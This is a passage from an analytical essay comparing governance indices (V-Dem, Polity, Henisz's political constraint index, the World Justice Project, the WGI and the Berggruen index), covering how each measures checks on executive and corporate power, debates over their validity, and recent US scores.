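V-Dem combines related questions into indices with Bayesian factor analysis, which estimates the single latent variable that best explains why the answers are correlated. The index of legislative constraints uses the two questions on investigations and others on whether legislators question officials and whether opposition parties can exercise oversight. The index of judicial constraints covers the independence of higher and lower courts, the government's compliance with their rulings and its respect for the constitution.

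Lührmann, Marquardt and Mechkova (2020), in *Constraining Governments*, built a broader set of indices from V-Dem's data. They define accountability as constraints on a government's use of power, through demands that it justify its actions and through possible sanctions. They divide it by who does the constraining:

- Vertical accountability comes from voters and political parties, mainly through elections.
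- Horizontal accountability comes from other state institutions, including legislatures, courts, prosecutors and ombudsmen.
- Diagonal accountability comes from the media and civil society, which can expose misconduct and put pressure on the other institutions.

A separate model combines these three into an overall accountability index. The horizontal index reuses most of the questions in V-Dem's judicial and legislative indices, so a high correlation with those indices is weak evidence that any of them is accurate.

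### Polity's seven categories

Polity codes constraints on the chief executive from 1 to 7. A 1 means unlimited authority, a 3 means slight to moderate limitations, a 5 means substantial limitations, and a 7 means that another body has power equal to or greater than the executive's. Even numbers cover intermediate cases. The other body can be undemocratic, such as a ruling party, a council of nobles or an army, so a dictator who has to bargain with a junta can score higher than one who rules alone.

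With this definition, researchers can compare a nineteenth-century monarchy with a modern republic. The scale is much less useful for comparing established democracies, because most of them have the top score. A legislature could become noticeably more passive without moving its country into a lower category. Polity also publishes no margins of error, so users cannot see which codings were uncertain.

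According to the Center for Systemic Peace's *The Polity Project*, the current dataset covers 167 countries with at least 500,000 people, from 1800 to 2018, although the Center continued its notes on the United States into early 2025. Its separate list of coups records a successful coup there on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office after winning an election. Many specialists who worry about American institutions would presumably reject that label, and the list doesn't include a range of expert answers that would show how contested it is.

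### Henisz's political constraint index

Henisz (2000), in *The Institutional Environment for Economic Growth*, wanted to know how credibly a government could promise investors that it would not change the rules. He thought that investors' risk ratings were too subjective and too loosely connected to political institutions. His index starts from veto players, meaning the institutions that must agree before a policy can change:

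constraint = 1 − expected range of policies that every veto player prefers to the current one

With one veto player, such as a president who needs nobody's consent, the executive can always get the policy it wants. Henisz sets the range at 1, so the constraint is 1 − 1 = 0.

For a system with two veto players, an executive and a single legislative chamber, he places their preferred policies and the current policy at ¼, ½ and ¾ on a line from 0 to 1. He treats the six possible orders as equally likely. In two of them, the current policy is in the middle, so the executive and the legislature want to move policy in opposite directions. Nothing can change, and the constraint is 1.

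In the other four, both want to move in the same direction. Suppose the current policy is at ¼, the executive's preference at ½ and the legislature's at ¾. The executive prefers anything between ¼ and ¾ to the current policy, because it is closer to ½. The legislature prefers anything above ¼. They can agree on any policy between ¼ and ¾, a range of ½, so the constraint is 1 − ½ = ½. The average over all six orders is

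(1 + 1 + ½ + ½ + ½ + ½)/6 = ⅔

Additional veto players add less and less. A second legislative chamber raises the score from ⅔ to only ⅘.

#### Adjusting for political parties

A legislature loyal to the president is a weak veto player. Henisz therefore adjusts the score for party control and for fractionalisation, F, which is the probability that two legislators picked at random belong to different parties. With one chamber, the score is ⅔ × F if the executive's party controls it and ⅔ × (1 − F) if the opposition does. Henisz reasons that a leader must bargain with a fragmented majority, while a fragmented opposition finds it harder to unite against the executive.

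If the executive's party controls a chamber, the constraint is ⅙ when F is ¼ and ½ when F is ¾. If the opposition controls the chamber, these two values are reversed.

The adjustment is meant to capture the effect of party control of the legislature, but it works poorly for a closely divided two-party system, where F and 1 − F are both about ½. In 1990, the United States had a Republican president and a Democratic Congress, with an F of 0.48 in one chamber and 0.50 in the other. *POLCON_2005 Codebook* (Henisz 2015) gives the formulas for a later version of the index, which counts only the executive and the two chambers. Under that version, the US score is 0.8 × (1 − 0.49), or 0.41. If the president's own party had controlled both chambers by the same margins, the score would have been almost the same, at 0.8 × 0.49, or 0.39.

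#### How objective the index is

The original version also counts courts and sub-federal units such as states, and gives the United States 0.83 for 1990. Henisz had no good historical data on judicial independence, so he treated courts as independent if a country's ICRG rating for law and order averaged at least 4 over 1985–1990, and applied the result to the whole period from 1960 to 1994. Because repression can also produce order, he excluded years in which Polity recorded too few limits on the executive. His index correlates at 0.71 with Polity's code for executive constraints, but this is weaker support than it looks because he used Polity data to build the index. Henisz acknowledged that the treatment of courts made the measure partly subjective.

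The index responds quickly to formal political change. During transitions in Peru, the Philippines, South Africa and South Korea, it changed in the same year, while the Polity and ICRG scores changed up to five years later or not at all. But it can miss changes in behaviour that don't alter seats or veto powers. It also treats all obstacles to new policy as constraints, including those that block useful reforms, such as Henisz's examples of labour market reform in Germany and fiscal reform in Brazil. The Wharton ESG Initiative's *The ESG Initiative presents an update to the POLCON dataset* announced data up to the end of 2020.

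### The World Justice Project's survey

The World Justice Project, an American non-governmental organisation, divides the rule of law into eight factors. One of these, constraints on government powers, has six parts: limits set by the legislature, limits set by the courts, independent auditing, punishment of officials for misconduct, checks by the media and civil society, and lawful transfers of power. It therefore covers all three types of accountability that Lührmann and her colleagues distinguish.

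The project converts answers to a scale from 0 to 1 and averages them, so a high score on one part can offset a low score on another. If a country's score for limits set by the legislature fell from 0.7 to 0.4 and the other five parts stayed the same, the factor score would fall by only 0.05.

The 2026 Rule of Law Index draws on more than 215,000 household surveys and 3,400 expert questionnaires from 143 countries and jurisdictions, according to Khaama Press' *Afghanistan Ranks 142nd in 2026 Rule of Law Index* (2026). That is an average of roughly 1,500 households and 24 experts each. The previous edition had more than 4,100 expert responses (World Justice Project, 2025), so some changes in the scores may come from changes in who replied.

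Adding households is useful because their mistakes should overlap less with those of academics. But few households could judge whether a parliamentary committee has enough power to obtain documents, so the project has to rely on its lawyers and scholars for that.

Researchers studying checks on power should use the constraints factor rather than the overall score, since the two can differ considerably. Afghanistan ranks 142nd of 143 overall but 125th on constraints, which is surprisingly high for a country under Taliban rule with no elected legislature. This may be because people who fear the authorities give guarded answers.

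### The United States in the 2026 editions

Only two of the four sources have current scores for the United States. The table also includes the result of applying Henisz's three-player formula to the Congress elected in November 2024, with Republican majorities of 220 to 215 in the House and 53 to 47 in the Senate. The calculation counts independents as Democrats.

| Source | Main evidence | Latest data | Result for the United States |
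|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem, liberal democracy | Country experts | End of 2025 | 0.57, down from 0.75 |
| World Justice Project, overall | Households and experts | 2026 edition | 0.67, down 1.8% |
| Polity, executive constraints | Coding into seven categories | 2018 | No current score |
| Henisz, three veto players | Veto powers and party seats | 2020 | 0.40 by the formula, under a Republican president |

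V-Dem describes the fall in American liberal democracy as by far the largest in a single year since 1789. Some of the steepest declines were in scores on the questions about whether the legislature or other bodies would investigate the executive. Democracy Without Borders quotes V-Dem's annual report as calling legislative constraints the "worst affected" aspect of American democracy, at their lowest point in over 100 years.

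V-Dem's 68% interval for the 2025 score is 0.51 to 0.62. A 90% interval, the kind the WGI use, would run from roughly 0.48 to 0.66. The 2024 score of 0.75 is well outside even the wider interval, so random disagreement among experts is unlikely to explain the drop. However, an error that most of the experts shared would not widen the interval.

The headline figure also measures much more than checks on the executive. Coppedge and colleagues give the formula as

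liberal democracy = 0.25P + 0.25L + 0.5PL

P is the electoral democracy score raised to the power of 1.585. L is the liberal component, which averages judicial constraints, legislative constraints, and a third index of individual liberty and equality before the law. The electoral score fell from 0.84 to 0.74, which implies that L fell from about 0.89 to 0.74. If L alone had fallen, liberal democracy would have dropped to about 0.66, roughly half of its actual decline, so the rest came from the fall in the electoral score. There was no national election in 2025, so V-Dem did not re-rate the conduct of elections. The sharp declines within the electoral score were in freedom of expression and the media.

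The World Justice Project recorded a much smaller decline. ABC Color's *Estados Unidos cae hasta el puesto 30 de 143 en el índice* (2026) reports that the United States fell from 27th to 30th, with its steepest drop in civil justice, where it fell ten places to 47th. La Opinión's *Índice mundial alerta sobre retroceso del Estado de derecho durante el gobierno* (2026) lists the country's new ranks on five of the eight factors, but not its rank on constraints on government powers. The World Justice Project ranked the country 36th on that factor in the 2025 edition.

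#### What the disagreement means

V-Dem and the World Justice Project both find that checks on executive power in the United States have weakened. The World Justice Project's *The United States ranks 26 out of 142 countries and jurisdictions* (2023) reports a 15% fall in its constraints factor since 2016. V-Dem's *U.S. Impeachment Inquiry Amid Declining Executive Oversight and Increased Executive Malpractice* describes a sharp downturn in several indicators between 2016 and 2017. Their agreement makes it less likely that the decline is an artifact of one questionnaire, though the experts in both projects probably follow the same news.

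The difference in size is harder to interpret. A drop of 0.18 on one scale can be consistent with a drop of about 0.01 on the other, since the scales have different units and the overall scores cover different things. The World Justice Project averages eight factors, so a fall of 0.08 in constraints alone would lower its overall score by only 0.01. Its October 2025 edition had already shown the sixth-largest decline of any country, which Business Law Today's *Rule of Law Recession Accelerates as Authoritarian Trend Deepens, WJP Index Finds* attributes partly to a lack of effective constraints on government. V-Dem's single drop for 2025 may therefore correspond to changes over two editions of the World Justice Project's index.

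If V-Dem and the World Justice Project still differed on constraints alone over the same months, the most likely explanation would be that they use different raters. V-Dem's academics may notice an institutional change before the public does, or they may overreact to a president whom many of them dislike. Separate results for the World Justice Project's households and experts would help test this explanation. If its experts had become as pessimistic as V-Dem's while households had barely changed their answers, the gap would come from who answered rather than how each project calculates its scores.

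A disagreement between V-Dem and Henisz's index would mean something different. Henisz's formula gives 0.40 for the current Republican Congress and 0.41 for the Democratic Congress that faced a Republican president in 1990. Congress has the same formal veto in both cases, but V-Dem's experts judge whether it would use its powers against the executive. If they are right, the United States has kept the constraint in law and lost much of it in practice. Records of subpoenas, hearings and compliance with court orders would test this better than a fifth index.

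## Conceptual analysis: do the definitions match oversight of powerful actors?

An index that measures something other than oversight would be of little help, even if its raters were perfectly accurate. Thomas (2009), in *What Do the Worldwide Governance Indicators Measure?*, suggested that users of the WGI might be relying on "wrong data, rather than poor data". Adding sources can reduce the noise in poor data, but even very precise data are wrong if they measure a different subject. Thomas accepted that much work had gone into the WGI's treatment of measurement error, and asked instead whether the scores had construct validity.

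### Thomas's charge and the reply

Psychologists developed construct validity in the 1950s to assess personality tests. Nobody can compare a score for shyness with the shyness itself, so psychologists check the test indirectly. A test has content validity if its questions match a clear definition of the concept. It has convergent validity if its scores correlate with the other measures that theory predicts they should. It also needs discriminant validity, which means that its scores don't correlate strongly with measures of different concepts.

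Thomas argued that the WGI defined some of its dimensions too loosely to pass the check on content and had published no evidence on the others. She also asked why it treated perceptions as noisy signals of governance, when a survey of perceptions might measure only perceptions.

*Response to "What Do the Worldwide Governance Indicators Measure?"* (Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi, 2009) argues that construct validity is the wrong test, because scholars have never agreed on a definition of governance and requiring measures to use an accepted definition would rule out all of them. It adds that there is "free entry" in the market for governance indicators, so a critic with a better definition could build a rival index and show that the scores differ, which Thomas had not done.

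They attacked convergent validity with a joke theory that corruption is lower in countries whose names come early in the alphabet, which Australia and Austria seem to support, as do Zambia and Zimbabwe. Under this theory, a valid corruption measure should correlate with alphabetical order. The WGI's control of corruption score would fail that test, with a correlation of only −0.06, while the alphabetical order of the World Bank's three-letter country codes would pass, with a correlation of 0.85. They also gave a serious example. If a researcher who believes that corruption holds back development chooses the corruption measure that correlates best with income, her data can only confirm her belief.

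The joke shows that a convergent test is only as good as the theory behind it, which is a reason to use well-supported theories. The circularity is a problem, but researchers can avoid it by checking a measure against one outcome and using it to study another. For example, they could compare corruption scores with the sums that auditors find missing, then use the scores to study growth. Kaufmann and colleagues were right that Thomas had not run any such test, so the validity of the WGI is neither proven nor disproven.

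In *Developing and evaluating governance indexes*, Gisselquist (2014) sides with Thomas on definitions but is closer to Kaufmann and colleagues on theory. She considers the WGI's one- or two-sentence definitions arguably its main weakness. "Voice", for instance, seems to come from the economist Albert Hirschman's work on how people respond to failing organisations, but Kaufmann and colleagues never explained how accountability fits with voice. But she thinks it is not necessarily bad if an index fails to behave as theory predicts.

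The dispute matters more for some uses of the indices than for others. A bank that wants to know how investors see a country can ignore Thomas's critique, because perceptions are what it wants to measure. An analyst who forecasts defaults only needs a score that predicts them, whatever it is called. The warning about circularity mainly concerns economists who test whether governance causes growth.

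Thomas's charge is most serious for people who act on a score's name without checking its definition. The WGI website carried a notice that the World Bank did not use the scores to allocate resources, but the Millennium Challenge Corporation did, and a country could lose aid because its "rule of law" score was too low. A researcher who uses "regulatory quality" in a model to measure the strength of regulators takes the same risk. The reply from Kaufmann and colleagues doesn't help either of them, because if the producers of an index may choose their own definitions, its users have to check that those definitions suit their purpose.

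### What regulatory quality rewards

Regulatory quality is the WGI dimension that sounds most like oversight of companies, but its definition covers only rules that promote private sector development. A regulator that withdraws a dangerous product might promote that development by increasing customers' trust in other products, or hinder it through costs and delays. The definition therefore leaves unclear whether strict oversight should raise or lower the score.

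The source questions that Jiang and colleagues list are more informative. Besides the World Economic Forum's poll, the sources include the World Bank's Enterprise Surveys of firms and a survey of managers by IMD, a Swiss business school. The table shows the most likely effect on some of the answers if a country created a strict and competent regulator that tested products before their release and could take them off the market.

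| Source | Question or rating | Likely effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise Surveys | Time managers spend dealing with regulations | Lower |
| World Economic Forum | Burden of regulation; ease of compliance | Lower |
| S&P Global | Regulatory burden | Lower |
| Economist Intelligence Unit | Excessive bureaucracy or red tape | Lower |
| IMD | Bureaucracy does not hinder business | Lower |
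| IMD | Competition law prevents unfair competition | None, unless the regulator also polices competition |
| World Justice Project | Regulatory enforcement | Higher |

Because the WGI average each source's questions, the size of the effect depends on how many questions the source supplies. The World Economic Forum supplies seven for this dimension, including ones on property rights and trade barriers. If the answers on burden and compliance each fell by 0.14 on the 0-to-1 scale, the source's value would fall by 0.28/7, or 0.04. The World Justice Project supplies only its enforcement score, so an improvement there would count in full. The gains and losses could cancel out, leaving the country's regulatory quality score unchanged even though its regulator had become much stronger.

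In the firm surveys, respondents rate the regulators that supervise them. Their answers are good evidence of what regulation costs them, but they have little reason to report benefits that go to the public. The World Economic Forum also asks how efficiently companies can challenge regulations through the legal system. A high score suggests that courts can check the government, but a rich company could use the same courts to delay a recall for years.

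According to GSDRC's *The Worldwide Governance Indicators Project*, critics have complained that commercial sources slant the WGI towards the priorities of business elites. For regulatory quality, any such slant follows partly from the definition. An index of how well rules promote business should probably include the views of businesses, so the questions have reasonable content validity for that purpose, but much less as a measure of whether a regulator can stop a company.

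Few of the WGI's 400 or so indicators directly address oversight of powerful actors. Experts rate whether the government bars companies that break procurement rules from later contracts, but only for African countries. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD) rated competition policy until 2018, but only in its own region.

Checks on the executive make up a larger part of the WGI, but they are combined with other subjects. The rule of law indicator includes both V-Dem's liberal component, which covers judicial and legislative constraints, and Gallup's questions on whether the respondent has recently been robbed or assaulted. A government that reduced street crime while ignoring its courts could therefore keep the same score.

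### Fukuyama's case for leaving out accountability

In *What Is Governance?*, Francis Fukuyama (2013) argued that political scientists had studied the institutions that check power but neglected the state that uses it. He defined governance as a government's ability to make and enforce rules and to deliver services, whether or not the government is democratic. He left out accountability so that researchers could test whether democracy improves governance. If free elections counted towards a governance score, democracies would score higher simply because they hold them.

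The separation is especially useful for studying companies, because regulators belong to the part of the state that uses power. A higher score on Henisz's index could mean that a state is less able to constrain companies, since each extra veto player makes it harder to pass a new law against a powerful firm.

Fukuyama used China to show how one score can mix two meanings of "rule of law". In 2010, China ranked at the 44th percentile on the WGI's rule of law indicator. He argued that it should have ranked lower if the term means that law binds the rulers, because the Communist Party faced no real legal constraints, and considerably higher if it means that the government rules others through general and predictable laws, which he called rule by law. A researcher cannot tell from the score alone whether Chinese courts could stop the government, a company, both or neither.

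One of his criticisms does not fit the current WGI. Following the political scientist Bo Rothstein, he cited a preference for "more rather than less regulation" as an example of the values built into the scores, but most of the regulatory quality questions favor less regulation.

#### Capacity and autonomy

Fukuyama proposed replacing existing scores with measures of a bureaucracy's capacity and autonomy. Capacity includes its resources, roughly indicated by tax revenue, and its officials' professional training. Autonomy is freedom from detailed political instructions. Officials with too little autonomy can't use their judgment, but those with too much can choose their own goals, as the armed forces of Imperial Germany and Japan did when they took over foreign policy. The best amount of autonomy rises with capacity, because an agency full of well-trained professionals can do more with fewer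 rules, while one full of incompetent political appointees needs strict rules.

Fukuyama also wanted data for each agency, because a national average can hide a few excellent agencies. Researchers had already built capacity measures for more than 300 Brazilian federal agencies. Anyone studying the oversight of one industry would learn more from agency-level data than from a country's score, but few countries have such data.

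Fukuyama rejected outcomes as a measure of the state's quality because they also depend on the society it governs. Two states with equal regulatory capacity can get different results if people in one are better organised to resist. Results also depend on the industry being regulated. A hundred inspectors may be enough for a thousand small bakeries but far too few for a single company with a large legal department and technology that outsiders barely understand. Neither Fukuyama's scheme nor any national index measures capacity relative to a particular actor.

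The journal *Governance* published several replies to Fukuyama. A common criticism, according to Washington Monthly's *Fukuyama on Measuring Governance* (2013), was that he concentrated on governments and ignored private actors. This gap matters for the study of oversight because his concept of autonomy concerns independence from politicians, and an agency that ministers leave alone may still depend on the industry it regulates for information and future jobs.

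### Lasting constraints or leaders' choices

Economists had raised a related problem with measuring outcomes nine years earlier. *Do Institutions Cause Growth?* (Glaeser, La Porta and colleagues, 2004) found that most of the indicators used to argue that institutions cause growth were conceptually unsuitable for the purpose. In that argument, institutions are lasting constraints on what leaders can do, but many of the indicators record outcomes, such as a low risk that the government will seize private property. That risk may be low because the courts would block a seizure, or because the current ruler does not want to seize anything.

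Glaeser and colleagues use Korea as an example. Dictators ruled both North and South from the end of the Korean War until about 1980 and faced few constraints, but the South grew much richer because its rulers chose better policies. South Korea became a democracy later, so its average score for the second half of the century is higher than the North's, which makes it look as if better institutions produced the growth. Glaeser and colleagues concluded that poor countries often escape poverty through good policies, many of them chosen by dictators, and improve their political institutions afterwards.

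The objection is serious for investors' ratings of expropriation risk and for the WGI's political stability score, since a country with a secure dictator can score well on both. It is less serious for V-Dem's hypothetical questions about whether official misconduct would be investigated. Henisz's measure of veto players also comes closer to capturing constraints, at least formal ones.

A ruler's good behaviour doesn't show whether he is constrained. He may leave private property alone because he expects to lose in court, but his country's record would look the same as that of a country whose ruler was never tempted to seize it. To tell the two apart, researchers need cases in which a leader tried to do something forbidden and either succeeded or failed.

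### Who constrains whom?

Most of these arguments concern constraints on governments. Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann (2000), in *Seize the State, Seize the Day*, studied the power of firms over the state instead. They used a 1999 survey of firms in post-communist countries by the World Bank and the EBRD, and distinguished three ways in which a firm can get what it wants from officials:

- Administrative corruption is bribery over how officials apply existing rules, as when a restaurant pays an inspector to overlook a dirty kitchen.
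- State capture is the use of private payments to shape the rules themselves, for example by buying votes in parliament.
- Influence also shapes the rules, but without such payments.

Few managers would admit to buying a law, so the survey asked how much their business was affected by other firms doing so. The questions covered the sale of parliamentary votes, presidential decrees and court decisions, among other things. The capture index is the share of firms that reported a significant effect, averaged across these questions. If 30% of firms in a country reported a significant effect from the sale of votes, 20% from decrees and 10% from court decisions, an index based on those three would be 20%.

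Hellman and his colleagues found that large, established firms with ties to the state tended to have influence, and that newer firms used capture to compete with them. Influence and capture both brought firms benefits, such as more secure property rights, while petty bribery did not. A measure that combines all three as corruption would not show these differences.

The capture index needs a separate measure of constraints on the government alongside it. Belarus and Uzbekistan had some of the lowest capture scores, but their governments kept tight control over the economy, so firms' lack of power over the state was hardly a sign of strong checks and balances.

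Kaufmann helped to create both the capture index and the WGI. The WGI's definition of corruption includes state capture, but most of the questions behind the score are about bribes, corruption in general or the government's efforts against it. The WGI still use the World Bank and EBRD's survey for this dimension, but the four items now used cover the size and frequency of bribes, bribery to get things done, and corruption as an obstacle to business. The Economist Intelligence Unit's rating of vested interests and cronyism is the closest that the global sources come to a question on capture.

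A country where companies legally shape the rules that bind them could therefore score very well on control of corruption. Martino Lena described the AI Office as relying on definitions of safety that partly follow the companies' own criteria. This would be influence rather than capture, since it involves no secret payments. To measure influence, researchers would need other records, such as lobbying disclosures, the authorship of draft rules and the jobs officials take after leaving office.

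### The 2026 Berggruen Governance Index

The Berggruen Governance Index comes close to the separation that Fukuyama wanted. It gives each country separate scores for democratic accountability, state capacity and the provision of public goods such as health care and education. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) produce the index with the Hertie School in Berlin and the Berggruen Institute, a think tank. Like V-Dem, the team combines its indicators with Bayesian latent variable models, according to UCLA Luskin's *Data*. The table shows the averages for the 145 countries in the 2026 edition, as reported in Democracy News Alliance's *Good news, bad news* (2026).

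| Score from 0 to 100 | Average in 2000 | Average in 2023 | Countries that rose | Countries that fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic accountability | 65 | 64 | 48 | 54 |
| State capacity | 48 | 49 | 56 | 57 |
| Public goods | 58 | 69 | 135 | 4 |

The one-point changes are probably too small to count as trends, and they hide large movements in both directions. Gambia improved the most across the three scores, and Nicaragua declined the most.

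With separate scores, researchers can study how accountability and capacity work together. *Toward a New Understanding of Governance* (Anheier, Lang and Knudsen, 2022) uses the 2022 edition to compare public goods in countries with different levels of capacity. Among countries with below-average capacity, the more accountable ones tended to have more difficulty reaching high public goods scores. The advantage of less accountable countries faded among those with above-average capacity. A single governance score would have hidden this pattern, though the pattern may have other causes, such as differences in income.

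Berggruen Institute's *2026 Berggruen Governance Index* (2026) also sorts countries into four groups. It describes 29 authoritarian and hybrid states, including China and the Gulf states, whose quality of life is comparable to that of 45 more democratic countries with weak state capacity. The groups are too broad to track checks on power within a country. Anheier and colleagues found that the United States declined significantly in both accountability and capacity between 2000 and 2019, yet it remains among the 39 consolidated democracies.

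The separation isn't perfect. In the 2022 edition, state capacity included "elite cohesion", meaning agreement among elites on policy goals. Cohesion may help a government act, but it could also mean that nobody with power is willing to oppose the government. A country's capacity score could then rise because of a change that weakened the checks on its government.

QoG's *Institutional Accountability Sub-index*, a description of the 2024 data from the University of Gothenburg, defines institutional accountability as the ability of state institutions to control the government. It does not mention firms, so private power is still missing. The closest item in the 2022 edition is "predictable enforcement", which is part of state capacity. A high score on that item would suggest that a state applies its rules consistently, but those rules could include a law that a company had helped to write.

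The index provides some support for Glaeser and colleagues' warning about outcomes. Public goods improved in 135 countries, but accountability fell in more countries than it rose in. A researcher who used better health and education as a proxy for stronger checks on power would have concluded that those checks had strengthened almost everywhere.

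## Statistical studies: do the indices separate what they name?

The Berggruen index separates accountability from state capacity, and the WGI divide governance into six dimensions. These divisions are useful only if the scores contain different information. If raters mostly record a general impression of how well a country is run, readers can learn little about its courts from its rule of law score.

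Laura Langbein and Stephen Knack tested the six WGI scores and concluded, in *The worldwide governance indicators and tautology* (2008), that they "do not discriminate usefully among different aspects of governance". In their view, each score reflects perceptions of the quality of governance in general, as does Transparency International's Corruption Perceptions Index. They reached the same conclusion in a journal article, *The Worldwide Governance Indicators: Six, One, or None?* (2010). If they are right, a researcher who uses regulatory quality to represent regulators and rule of law to represent courts has largely used the same information twice.

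### One factor or six concepts

Across countries, the six scores correlate strongly with one another. Langbein and Knack used factor analysis, which looks for a few unobserved variables that could account for the correlations between many observed ones, and path analysis, which represents a chain of causes as a set of regressions. As Drumm (2015) explains in *Distinguishing Earth, Water, Fire, and Air*, a Harvard undergraduate thesis, they compared three models:

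- In the causal model, the dimensions are separate things that affect one another. Weak voice and accountability might lead to corruption, for example.
- In the measurement model, all six scores are signs of a single underlying quality, good government.
- The mixed model combines the two.

All three fitted the data about equally well, and Langbein and Knack took this as evidence that the scores do not measure distinct concepts.

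In *Response to "The Worldwide Governance Indicators: Six, One, or None"*, Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi (2010) argued that the models fitted equally well because they described the same correlations in different ways. Suppose that voice and accountability correlates with control of corruption at 0.8. A regression of one on the other then explains 0.8², or 64%, of the variation. A single common factor that is equally related to both explains 80% of the variation in each. Both figures follow from the 0.8, so neither helps determine which model is true. Kaufmann and colleagues compared this to education and earnings, which are different things but may correlate because education raises pay or because able people get more of both.

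The reply is convincing about causes, but it reduces the problem to two scores. One common factor can always account for a single positive correlation, but it may fail to reproduce the 15 correlations among six scores. For example, if voice and accountability correlated at 0.9 with political stability, and government effectiveness at 0.9 with regulatory quality, while the correlations across the two pairs were only 0.3, an analyst would need at least two factors. Langbein and Knack's finding that one factor accounts for much of the variation therefore suggests that the scores do not fall into clearly separate groups, such as one for checks on the government and another for its capacity.

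The scores are still not interchangeable. A single factor can explain most of the variation across 200 economies even if some of them have large gaps between their scores, such as the gap between effectiveness and accountability in emerging East Asia. Drumm pooled the WGI with three other indices and found four factors, including one for a state's effectiveness in carrying out decisions and another for its responsiveness to citizens. The number of factors depends partly on which indicators an analyst includes, so Drumm's student thesis, which used different data, does not refute Langbein and Knack. But it is some evidence that more detailed ratings can separate capacity from accountability better than the six WGI scores do.

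### Shared causes and shared raters

The World Bank accepts that the dimensions correlate and gives two reasons. One is that the things they measure affect each other. Jiang and colleagues suggest that political stability makes effective policymaking easier, and that good regulation may depend on impartial courts. The other is that many sources supply data for several dimensions, so the same raters' mistakes can enter more than one score. Kaufmann and Kraay (2024) say in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators: Methodology and 2024 Update* that this makes it implausible to treat the errors in different dimensions as independent.

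Scores could make two dimensions look more or less closely related than they are, depending partly on whether the same raters score both. Suppose the true levels of the two dimensions correlate at 0.5, and each score contains an error with half the variance of the true level. If different raters make unrelated errors in the two dimensions, the scores will correlate at 0.5/1.5, or 0.33. If the same raters make the same error in both, the correlation will be (0.5 + 0.5)/1.5, or 0.67.

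Repeating Langbein and Knack's analysis on the current scores would first require removing the indicators that have counted towards two dimensions since 2025. A better test of discriminant validity would also use different raters for each dimension. For example, a researcher could calculate rule of law from household surveys and control of corruption from expert ratings, then compare their correlation with the usual one. A much lower correlation would suggest that shared raters had produced much of the original one, although differences in reliability between surveys and experts could also lower it. The World Bank publishes enough of the underlying data to try this.

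The correlation, whatever its cause, makes it hard to tell which dimension matters for an outcome. If two scores correlate at 0.9 and a researcher puts both in a regression, the standard error on each coefficient is 2.3 times what it would be if the scores were uncorrelated. If a study finds that rule of law predicts investment but regulatory quality does not, the result could easily reverse with a few different countries in the sample.

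### Correlated error

Errors can also correlate within a dimension, although the UCM assumes they do not. Kaufmann and his colleagues used simulations in 1999 to show that correlated errors would make the true margins wider than the published ones.

The invented country with three sources shows by how much. Its estimate was 1.0, with an error variance of 1/8, or 0.125, and a margin of about ±0.58. Now suppose that the errors of every pair of sources correlate at 0.5, while the weights and the sources' own error variances stay the same. Each pair adds the following to the error variance of the estimate:

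2 × 0.5 × (weight × σ of one source) × (weight × σ of the other)

Weight times σ is 0.25 for source A, 0.18 for B and 0.125 for C. The pairs add 0.044 (A and B), 0.031 (A and C) and 0.022 (B and C) to the error variance. The unrounded total is 0.098, which raises the variance from 0.125 to 0.223. Its square root is 0.47, and multiplying that by 1.64 gives a margin of about ±0.77, a third wider than before.

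In practice, the damage could be worse, because the model would also overestimate the sources' reliability. If every source had an error variance of 1 and every pair of errors correlated at 0.5, the values from any two sources would correlate at 0.75. The model would treat all of this agreement as governance and estimate an error variance of only ⅓. Its margin for a country with nine such sources would be ±0.31, although the real uncertainty would be about ±1.

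Kaufmann and Kraay note that adjusting the weights would be easy if someone knew how strongly the sources' errors correlated. But nobody observes either the true level of governance or the errors, so the agreement between two sources does not show how much of it comes from governance and how much from shared errors.

#### Do the sources borrow from each other?

Critics including Christiane Arndt, Charles Oman and Knack argued in 2006 that the WGI's sources were not independent. According to GSDRC, they thought this reduced the benefit of combining sources and gave repeated errors too much influence. Direct evidence of some borrowing comes from the WGI team, which has dropped parts of the Heritage Foundation's index and the EBRD's ratings because their producers began to rely explicitly on other data sources.

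In *Worldwide Governance Indicators Project: Answering the Critics* (2007), Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi collected 11 criticisms from four papers and rejected all of them. To the criticism that the sources are interdependent, they replied that such sources were unlikely to make exactly the same errors, and that sources might agree because they were accurate. Both statements are true, but a correlation of only 0.5 between errors widens the margin of error by a third.

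Kaufmann and Kraay's 2024 paper repeats an indirect test they first published in 2006. They reasoned that commercial risk raters are more likely to share errors with each other than with company managers. They compared four commercial raters (the Economist Intelligence Unit, Crisis24, the PRS Group and S&P Global) with two surveys of managers for every year since 2005. If the raters copied each other, they should agree more closely among themselves than with the managers. If they also adjusted their scores each year to remove past differences, their agreement should grow over time.

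In five of the six dimensions, the raters agreed with each other no more than they agreed with the managers. Their agreement did not increase over time in any dimension. Kaufmann and Kraay call this evidence "suggestive, not conclusive", which seems right. It is decent evidence against widespread copying among these four companies after 2005, but it does not cover the NGOs and academic institutes that supply about half of the data on voice and accountability. The comparison also cannot detect an error that raters and managers share. Both groups follow the business news, and if a boom makes both think better of a government, their answers will agree even if governance has not improved.

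### Does economic growth raise the ratings?

Marcus Kurtz and Andrew Schrank argued in the *Journal of Politics* that this kind of halo effect is a serious problem. *Growth and Governance* (Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi 2006) summarises their claim, which is that short-term growth drives perceptions of governance. Kurtz and Schrank tested it by comparing governance ratings with countries' recent growth. They also argued that there was much more reason to believe growth and development improve governance than the reverse. The journal printed the reply and a rejoinder from Kaufmann and colleagues in the same 2007 issue.

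A correlation between recent growth and governance ratings has at least three possible explanations. Raters may give a government credit for a boom it did nothing to cause. Better governance may have produced the growth. Or growth may have improved governance, for example by paying for more judges and inspectors. Only the first is a halo effect. Kurtz and Schrank themselves hold that growth improves governance, which weakens their case against the ratings, because raters would then have a good reason to raise a growing country's score.

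Kaufmann and colleagues made a similar point in their 2007 answer to critics. They considered the evidence for halo effects weak and thought the correlation might reflect a causal relationship between good governance and economic success. They also answered the charge that the WGI reflect only business interests, arguing that businesspeople's perceptions differ little from those of other groups. This similarity is evidence against business bias, but much weaker evidence against a halo effect, because a boom could influence households' perceptions too.

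Raters could also favour countries for being rich, whether or not they have grown recently. Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi reviewed the evidence for this halo effect in a chapter for a handbook on corruption and found it "lacking". But that is not strong evidence against the effect, because income, growth and real institutional quality tend to be correlated.

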